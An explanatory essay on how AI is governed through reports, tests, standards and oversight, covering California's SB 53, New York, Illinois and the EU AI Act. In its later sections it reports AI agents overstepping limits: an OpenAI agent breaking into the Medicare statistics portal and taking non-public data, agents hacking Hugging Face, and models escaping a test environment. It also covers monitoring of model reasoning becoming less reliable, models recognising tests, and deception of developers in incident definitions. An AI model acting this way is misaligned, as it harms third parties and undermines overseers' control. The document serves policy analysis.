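# Documentation-based and test-based instruments for governing AI

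## Four ways to check an AI system

AI governance is the laws, rules and working practices through which governments, companies and others try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on evidence about what an AI system does, and those who know most about a system are usually those who sell it. A governance instrument is a rule or practice that makes someone produce, check or act on such evidence. It may bind the developer, the organisation that builds the system, or the deployer, the organisation that uses it on or for other people. These are often different companies, and each tends to hold evidence that the other lacks.

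Four instruments recur in laws and company policies: written reports, tests, verifiable technical standards and multi-stakeholder oversight.

### One hiring tool, four checks

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. The company trained it on ten years of its customers' hiring decisions, so a CV scores well if it resembles the CVs of people who got jobs. A supermarket chain buys the tool, and its recruiters read only the CVs that score above 70. The tool may repeat biases in the past hiring decisions. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes an experimental hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned. It favoured men because the historical data behind it came overwhelmingly from male applicants.

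The supermarket could begin by asking for a written report. A documentation-based instrument relies on an account of a system, or of how an organisation manages it, usually written by the maker. One common form is the model card, a published document on a model's intended use, test results, limits and risks. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), from the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, reviews 37 proposed methods of documenting AI. They typically cover where the data came from, who or what labelled it, how the developer cleaned it and which uses to avoid. From such documentation the supermarket would learn that "good applicant" in the training data meant "someone a manager chose to hire", and that nobody had looked at how those people then did the job. A tester who saw only the scores could not easily discover this.

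The file contains only what the developer knew and chose to write down. If the developer never compared women's scores with men's, the comparison will be missing. Even if the file is thorough, outsiders may never see it. Winecoff and Bogen separate documentation from transparency because a company can keep complete records internally and publish a summary without the relevant details. They also looked at 21 empirical studies of documentation in use and found mixed support for the benefits its advocates expect, such as better-informed users and developers who stop to think about ethics.

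A test-based instrument involves running the system, or analysing its recorded outputs, and measuring the result. A structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves is also called an evaluation. Suppose the supermarket's logs cover 600 male and 400 female applicants, and 180 of the men (30 per cent) and 80 of the women (20 per cent) scored above 70. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, a ratio of about 0.67. If the supermarket had set a ratio of 0.8 as its pass threshold, the score fixed in advance that decides whether a system passes, the tool has failed. New York City's required bias audits of hiring software are based on this kind of calculation.

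A tester might also submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name, and find no difference in how the tool treats them. Both results can be right, because the tool may ignore names and still mark people down for career gaps, which more women than men have. Coglianese and Crum likewise argue that a ban on racial variables achieves little if a model can pick up the pattern from zip codes. Neither test can show whether the rejected applicants would have been good at the work, because the supermarket never employed them.

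A verifiable technical standard is an agreed specification precise enough for an outsider to check whether a product meets it. Many standards are less precise. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) distinguishes technical standards, which cover things like file formats, interfaces and test procedures, from management standards, which set out how an organisation should run its processes and handle risk. A technical standard for CV tools might require the tool to log every score with the time and the model version, in a fixed format, and to give the same CV the same score twice. Two engineers who checked this separately would get the same answer. They would not learn whether the tool treats women fairly, since a tool can discriminate consistently and still log every score correctly. The standard would still be useful, because without the logs nobody could have calculated the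 two-thirds figure. How much regulators can rely on such specifications is an open question in Europe, where the EU's AI Act depends on harmonised standards.

Multi-stakeholder oversight is scrutiny of a system or its maker by several parties with different interests, such as affected people, independent experts and officials. Mueller and Yoo note that "multistakeholder" has no universally accepted definition, but it generally involves two or more classes of actors who share authority over a matter of public concern. Sharing authority is the hardest part of that definition to meet, and a company that only invites comments has not done so. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* makes a related proposal to separate ownership or control of an AI system from participation in managing its risks, so that others with expertise, capacity and independence can take part.

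A panel to check the CV tool could include a recruiter, a union representative, a statistician, a labour inspector and a few applicants whom the tool rejected. Someone who spent six years raising children might ask why a gap in employment lowers an applicant's score, a question the developer's engineers had never considered. The panel could also ask whether the supermarket should use the tool at all, which test scores can't settle. But the panel would need the file and the logs to see patterns across 1,000 applications. Unless it has power over the purchase, the supermarket can ignore its advice.

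The instruments overlap. Test results usually reach outsiders in documents, and Winecoff and Bogen say that good model documentation should include how the developer tested for performance and for relevant risks. A standard may prescribe a test method, and a panel spends much of its time reading reports. An audit is an examination of a system, or of claims about it, against stated criteria by someone other than its maker or user. It can consist of reading files, running tests or both. So when a law demands "a report of test results", what the instrument is called matters less than whether anyone besides the company can run the test.

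### Four questions to ask of any check

Readers can compare checks as different as a city's hiring law and a laboratory's safety report by asking four questions. Who produces the evidence? Is the evidence about the maker's process, the system's properties or its effects? Who can repeat the check? What happens if the result is bad?

Who can produce the evidence depends partly on who has access to the information. The CV tool's developer knows the training data, while the supermarket knows who applied and who got an interview. A law that put every duty on the developer would not produce the selection rates of real applicants, because even an honest developer doesn't have that data.

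Process, properties and effects are easy to confuse because companies tend to report them side by side. A company that says its engineers take a course on bias is describing its process. If the tool gives the same score to two CVs with different names, that is a property of the tool. If fewer women get interviews at the supermarket, that is an effect, and it also depends on whether recruiters overrule the scores or follow them blindly. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A careful team can build a biased tool, and a tool that looks even-handed in the laboratory can do harm in a shop that receives unusual applications.

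Outsiders need access to the system, the data or the logs to repeat a check. Without it, they can rely only on the reputation of whoever ran the check. The consequences come from the rules around the instrument, not the instrument itself, so the same ratio of 0.67 could lead to a fine, a withdrawn product, an awkward newspaper story or nothing. Rules can even discourage checking. If the supermarket must publish a bad ratio but has no duty to calculate one, it has a good reason not to calculate it.

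### Rules about means, performance and management

Regulators faced these choices long before AI. The usual account of regulation gave them two options, to prescribe the means or to prescribe the result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) added a third. It divides an organisation's activity into three stages: planning, acting and output. Technology-based rules apply at the acting stage and tell firms which equipment or steps to use. Performance-based rules set the outcome and let firms choose the method. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require firms to analyse the risks they create, draw up procedures to control them and, in most versions, follow those procedures and keep records.

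A government could apply any of the three kinds of rule to the CV tool. It could order developers to remove names and dates of birth before scoring (means). It could require that women pass at a rate at least 80 per cent of men's (performance). Or it could require each developer to work out how its tool might discriminate, write a plan to prevent that, and show an inspector that staff carry it out (management). These kinds of rule correspond loosely to the four instruments. Performance rules need tests, management rules produce mostly documents, and rules on means often look like technical standards.

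Coglianese and Lazer argue that the type of rule that suits a problem depends on how cheaply the government can measure the outcome it cares about and how similar the regulated firms are, both at one moment and over time. Where firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can find a good method once and require every firm to use it. Where it can measure outcomes cheaply, it can set a target. Where it can do neither, the case for management-based rules is strongest, because firms know far more than the government about how their own operations cause harm.

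Meat inspection is one of their main examples. For most of the twentieth century, US inspectors examined carcasses by sight and smell, the "poke and sniff" method, which does not detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to identify the points in its process where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it and record the results. The department also kept a performance element, sampling for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Neither sampling nor plans would have been enough alone. Laboratories test only a little of the meat, and some of it has to leave the plant before the results come back, while a firm that must write a plan has an incentive to write one that costs it little.

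Management-based regulation can require firms only to make a plan, or also to carry it out. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but not to follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer expect a planning requirement alone to work only where a firm's interests overlap substantially with the public's. The CV developer's interests overlap with the public's to some extent, since its customers want good applicants of either sex, but it has much less reason to pay for an expensive correction that no customer would notice.

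Coglianese and Crum apply the theory to AI. They call fixed rules on design or outcome "guardrails", and think such rules are mostly unworkable because AI systems change quickly and differ so much in purpose, construction and training data. They prefer a "leash", a flexible approach with human oversight. Firms would document what a system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, monitor it in use and revise their plans, and regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. Coglianese and Crum also accept a fixed rule alongside the leash where a specific danger has a well-understood remedy, such as requiring a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

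As evidence that management-based rules work, Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic air pollution in US states that adopted planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning became compulsory. In both fields, researchers could eventually count the emissions or illnesses, at least in aggregate, and so find out whether the planning had helped. But nobody keeps a register of people whom a CV-screening tool wrongly rejected. In theory, management-based rules are best suited to areas where outcomes are hard to measure, which are also the areas where it will be hardest to learn whether the rules work.

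The argument from variety is also weaker for narrow tools, as Coglianese and Crum themselves acknowledge. They write that an AI-assisted car brake can reasonably face the same performance test as any other brake. A CV tool seems closer to the brake than to a general-purpose chatbot, because it does one job and part of its output is easy to count.

### When checking becomes ritual

Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may simply "go through the motions" of producing the required analyses. They propose some form of auditing, by regulators or third parties. The best-known sceptic of auditing is the accounting scholar Michael Power. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing had spread from company finances to medicine, technology, the environment and teaching, and traced the growth to political demands for accountability that had outrun what auditors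 could deliver.

An auditor can seldom observe the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they examine the organisation's own system of control. The organisation then tends to reshape itself to be easy to examine, with targets, forms and signatures. Power concludes, in a passage from the book quoted in Times Higher Education's *In checking, we trust*, that an organisation's effectiveness is "not so much verified as constructed" to suit the audit. An auditor checking the CV tool this way would ask whether the developer has a bias policy, whether a director signed it and whether a committee reviews it each year. The auditor could get a yes to all three questions without looking at any of the tool's scores.

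One explanation for why people keep paying for audits is that audits confer legitimacy whether or not they find anything. Power's later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, adds a model of what happens inside organisations, in which routinely leaving an audit trail gradually shapes people's habits. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents this model as a belated answer to critics of the original book, who had asked what mechanism makes the effects of auditing persist.

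Power describes a general tendency but gives no way to tell in advance which audits will be empty. A serious audit and a ritual one may leave identical paperwork. His account does expose a difficulty in the management-based approach, because auditors may go through the motions of auditing just as firms may go through the motions of planning. In 2003, Coglianese and Lazer feared that firms would treat planning as a "paper exercise", and they expected private certifiers to be somewhat lax with the clients who pay them. Public inspectors don't reliably solve this problem. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 finding by Congress's audit office that government meat inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the expertise to judge a plan for controlling microbes.

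The meat rules suggest a partial solution, which is to give the checker some evidence that does not come from the firm's paperwork. A sample tests positive or negative for *Salmonella* regardless of what is written in the firm's plan. The equivalent for the CV tool is to let an auditor run it on applications the auditor chooses.

### What a test score measures

One common problem with tests is poor construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is used to decide about. Coglianese and Crum describe a model for chest X-rays that might sort the scans by the timestamps in their corners and ignore the patient's chest. If sick and healthy patients' scans happened to carry different timestamps, the model could score very well on a test made of such scans, but the score would not measure diagnostic skill.

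Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose supermarkets choose between CV tools by how often each one agrees with expert recruiters on 500 published CVs. Developers will soon tune their tools to those 500 CVs, which will raise the scores without improving the shortlists for actual vacancies.

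The X-ray test was poor from the start, with no cheating involved. The 500 CVs may have been a good test until money depended on it. Keeping the CVs secret helps in the second case, because developers cannot tune a tool to CVs they have never seen, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

### Evaluations that pass for standards

In AI, the company whose product is being tested often also decides what the test should measure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that the authority of such evaluations is borrowed and unearned. They start from the definition used by NIST, the US standards agency, which describes a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional body. They draw three features from this definition: standards are technical, they rest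 on consensus, and the consensus comes from subject experts, often with a standards body's approval.

Abdu and Jacobs argue that in other industries, a standards body deliberates first and evaluators then check products against what it agreed. In AI, the evaluation comes first and takes the place of the agreement, which they call a "sleight of hand". Because companies describe their evaluations in the language of standards, the public and officials come to see the results as neutral and settled, and the companies as experts on the subjects evaluated, such as child safety, elections or bias. Decisions that belonged to regulators and specialists in those fields gradually shift to the companies. And since there is little agreement on which evaluation suits which purpose, a company can choose the ones that make it look good.

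For example, the developer of the CV tool could invent a "fair hiring score", award itself 94 and print the number in its brochure. The supermarket's purchasing department might then file the brochure as if it were a certificate, even though no employment lawyer, recruiter or job applicant helped decide what 94 means.

One weakness of the argument is that it relies largely on statements by companies and agencies, such as passages from OpenAI's safety pages, which are better evidence of how these organisations talk than of how officials decide. The US Senate testimony of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also fits the argument poorly. He said that the science of testing AI systems was "in its infancy", far behind that for aircraft and cars. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation while keeping industry expertise at the centre. They may be right, but Amodei was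 not presenting the tests as settled standards.

The contrast with real standards is also less sharp than the metaphor suggests, and Abdu and Jacobs concede much of this. Firms have used standards for marketing, critics have long complained of industry's outsized role in writing them, and from about the 1980s small consortia of companies began to skip the wider deliberation. Mueller and Yoo add that one firm's design can become a de facto standard by winning the market, as Nvidia's CUDA software did in AI computing. They nonetheless want private consensus standards to play a large part in governing AI. They admit that standards are voluntary and open to industry capture, but argue that the fair comparison is with actual legislation and its faults, and that standards bodies can draw on people close to the technology, adapt faster and work across borders. This is a respectable case for standards,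 but it does not support an evaluation that a company designed on its own, without the process Mueller and Yoo are defending.

Universities and government institutes also design evaluations, and outsiders who can rerun a company's test don't have to take its word for the score. Giving outsiders access would therefore address some of the worry about authority. But someone still has to choose what to measure and where to set the threshold. The developer's score of 94 might be fully reproducible even if the test left out everyone with a career gap.

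Abdu and Jacobs do not think that making evaluations more like standards would be enough to solve this. They mostly advise policymakers to agree on meaningful standards before evaluating anything, and to give the public interest a voice in both setting the standards and doing the evaluations. For the supermarket, that would mean having applicants and a labour inspector help decide how large a gap between men and women is too large before anyone examines the logs.

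## Safety reports by frontier AI developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Until recently, developers could choose how much to tell outsiders about their frontier models. In July 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, noted that model cards were voluntary and that developers were inconsistent about whether and when they published them and what they included. California and the European Union have since made some reporting compulsory, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

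### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document to accompany a trained model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The card would give the model's basic details, intended uses, training and testing data, performance measures, ethical considerations and known caveats. Its most distinctive part was a set of results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women or younger men. The paper included sample cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity.

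Mitchell and colleagues wanted to keep people from using a model for unsuitable tasks and to reveal differences in performance that an average hides. A smile detector could be right 95 per cent of the time overall but much less often for older men, and a camera maker would want to know that before buying it.

People use frontier models for thousands of tasks, unlike a smile detector, which has only one. Developers of frontier models now usually publish a system card, a longer document that covers the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. For example, in the card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, the company rated the model "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its internal safety policy (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This rating means that the model can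 carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) discusses two other passages. One covers tests of what Astra could do if misused. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses during a test, the tester can't tell whether it could have complied. OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, assuming that the model had the dangerous ability. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But a rival that counted refusals as failures would report a lower figure for the same behaviour, and someone comparing the two cards could easily mistake the gap for a difference between the models.

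In the other passage, on monitoring, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to follow, and that following it had become a less reliable way to catch the model planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment (its trained tendency to behave as intended), and wrote that it would accept no further loss in its ability to monitor reasoning. Few outsiders could have discovered this themselves. Outsiders also have little means of judging whether the alignment is good enough to rely on, especially since some frontier models can recognise when they are being tested.

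### Scoring what companies disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other US universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of these scores. A foundation model is trained broadly so that people can adapt it to many tasks, and frontier models are the most capable foundation models.

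The Index has 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each one its disclosures satisfy. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. For instance, the team looks for a company's five largest sources of licensed data, the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun its risk tests, and any record of misuse. The team asks each company for a report, gathers public information itself if the company declines, and discusses the scores with the company.

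The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had scores in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but see little benefit in a very high one.

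The averages are a poor guide to change over time. In 2024 the team began to accept information that companies had not previously made public, which accounts for much of that year's rise. In 2025 it rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to satisfy. The 2024 average of 58 and the 2025 average of 40 are therefore based on different standards.

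The 2024 and 2025 editions also assessed different sets of companies. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were new, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall from 2024 would have been about half as large. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the team approached them also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so part of the decline in the average may reflect less willingness to submit one.

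Some evidence of decline does not depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and that Google released the Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Disclosure probably got worse at several large developers, but the averages can't show by how much.

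Scores measure how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true or the model is safe. They also depend heavily on what the scorer considers important. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, built a rival scorecard and gave xAI about 80 per cent. They assigned 45 per cent of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, subjects on which xAI's card for Grok 4.1 contains a lot of information, while the Index includes many questions about data, computing and economic impact. They also had three AI models vote on whether each item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The Index is probably more reliable on any one company, because its team checked the evidence by hand.

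Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with the documents for five frontier models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings. Anyone comparing models on a single risk must therefore first find where each developer discusses it. More than 90 per cent of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65 per cent had anything on safety evaluation, and often not much.

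### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect at the start of 2026. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but judged their reporting too inconsistent to protect the public.

SB 53 applies to two groups of companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Outsiders can't easily count a company's training operations, and Wan and colleagues found that training compute is one of the subjects companies are most secretive about. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions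 every year and to prefer ones that outsiders can verify.

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Public |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | By release | Public |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large developers | By release | Public |
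| Summarise risks from internal use of models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Run an anonymous channel for staff concerns | Large developers | Monthly updates to the person who raised the concern | Company officers and directors |

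The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. The company chooses the content. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". But a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is management-based regulation of the kind that requires firms to carry out their plans as well as write them.

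At release, every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A large developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply. Developers can publish all this in a system card. They can redact trade secrets or security details if they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

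Companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before they release it. According to the Carnegie researchers, the July 2025 version of the bill would have made developers assess the risks of such use and publish the results, which no major developer was doing at the time. The final law requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" they have made.

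The incident rules depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model evading control. A critical safety incident is one of four events:

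- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

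If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The new whistleblower rules bar developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. But the rules protect only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

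The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company that counts as large. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but risks no fine under that clause.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to closely match California's law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists two remaining differences: New York has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it lacks California's whistleblower provisions. Illinois followed in July 2026. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that large AI companies there must write a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The audit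 could matter more than any difference in deadlines because someone other than the developer would check the developer's account. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so one state's audit rule may have effects well beyond that state.

In the EU, the legal duties come from the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the code documents each model in a standard form, including its design, training data and energy use. It gives this documentation on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and shares part of it with businesses that build on the model. For the most capable models, the company also writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The Act presumes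 that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

California and the EU differ mainly in who reads the report. California's release reports are public, and the state receives little else before a model comes out. In the EU, the regulator gets a fuller report than the public, which may see only a summary.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also had powers that California lacks. According to Martino Lena, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. SB 53 does not give any official the power to test a model. If a developer reported that its model could not help make a weapon, the AI Office could test the model to check, while a Californian official would have to look for a contradiction in the paperwork or wait for a whistleblower.

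Martino Lena still thinks the AI Office is poorly placed, because the code specifies the stages at which companies must disclose something but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. The proposed remedy is a public list, kept by the regulator, of the points where a developer must make a judgement call. Each developer would have to record its decisions, such as "we counted refusals as successes", and its reasons in the same place as its competitors. The list would make reports easier to compare, but it would not directly make any model safer, because it would not tell developers what to decide.

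### A complaint against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Nolan and Forlini, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but none of their system cards mentions the tiers.

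OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy that it calls the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as explaining how its practices match legal requirements. The Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. This gap was awkward for OpenAI because its own models had broken out of a test environment that year.

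The complaint looks plausible given the wording of SB 53, which requires release reports to summarise the assessments made under the published framework. If OpenAI's reply were a sufficient defence, a developer could show the state one policy and follow another. But these are allegations from a campaign group, and only the Attorney General can take them to court.

Before the law took effect in 2026, a missing risk tier would have been a broken promise with no legal penalty. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that companies must now follow the rules they set, though it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". An outsider without access to the model can find a missing tier by comparing two public documents, then ask the state to act. But the outsider can't tell from those documents whether a tier would have been correct.

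### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by itself) hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

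OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

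83 days passed between the breach and the email, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of them. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed. For almost three months, anyone else who discovered it could have used it. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. But by then the Australian government had lost the chance to investigate soon after the breach, and had to begin with the company's account. The delay also damaged trust. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

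OpenAI probably did not break any AI reporting law by waiting. Under SB 53, the breach would have had to fit one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, nobody stole the model's weights, and the harm was far below $1 billion. The remaining kind involves deception, but the published account describes an agent that broke into someone else's server, with no sign that it deceived OpenAI to escape monitoring. California had already interpreted the definition narrowly that summer, after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered that hack to be below the reporting threshold.

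Even if the breach had qualified, SB 53 would have given Australia limited help. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a report would have been due by about 27 August, ten weeks after the break-in. A stricter deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's review found the breach. The report would also have gone confidentially to California's emergency office, which may pass such reports to the US federal government and to state bodies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

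European law has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the Hugging Face hack was not a "serious incident" under the Act's definition, because it hit no critical infrastructure, did not physically damage property, and caused no known infringement of fundamental rights that was serious enough to qualify. LawAI adds that the Commission has recognised in its guidelines that this definition does not fit frontier models well. It is uncertain whether any reading of the definition would cover a breach of an Australian server by a model in internal use.

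Australia had no mandatory scheme for AI incidents. A government review has since recommended that Australia "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the review's findings. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting (Xinhua, *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). In August OpenAI had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

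A rule written with this case in mind would need a lower threshold than mass casualties. It would also need to require the company to search its logs for incidents and to notify the victim directly, at an address that someone monitors around the clock. Without a duty to search, a company could avoid reporting by never looking, and deadlines that begin at discovery give it no reason to look quickly.

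### How far to rely on a developer's report

The best argument for reports is that developers know things nobody else does. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, which found it in records that no outsider held. The same is true of the decline in monitoring that OpenAI described in the Astra card. A regulator with excellent testers might eventually have found that decline, but could hardly have found the breach by testing the model.

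Reports can also keep pace with the technology. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point when technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A company can add a new risk to its framework in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute.

A published commitment also gives the state something to enforce, as the complaint about the missing tiers illustrates. But if California enforces frameworks strictly while accepting vague ones, companies will probably write vaguer frameworks. OpenAI faces the complaint because it promised something specific. A company that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would be much less likely to break its promise, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of precision. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same incentive to be vague in food-safety plans.

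The main objection to these reports is that an interested party writes them. The developer chooses the tests, decides how to count a refusal and picks the results to emphasise, so it can mislead readers without lying. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose that they have tested for risks but often omit details that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. They also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. Such overlap can inflate the scores. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that developers publish their reports in a shared machine-readable format, which would make omissions easier to spot but would not give anyone a reason to believe the entries.

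The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to firmer rules. In this model, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and want California to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Since working on the report, one of the writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

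So far, California's legislation provides more fully for trusting developers' reports than for verifying them. Illinois's audits and the AI Office's power to run tests come closer to checking whether a report is true, though both are only months old. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could also check reports, but SB 53 lets the companies decide whether to give them access.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the state's reading of the threshold, the Hugging Face hack would not count as a critical safety incident, and the Medicare breach almost certainly would not either.

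## Technical files and harmonised standards in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to show that their products meet legal requirements before selling them, much as older European laws do for lifts and toys. These systems could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that works as a safety component in certain regulated products. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

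A tool that ranks CVs falls under Annex III, so the company that sells one to the supermarket will have to comply. Its duties were to begin in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late.

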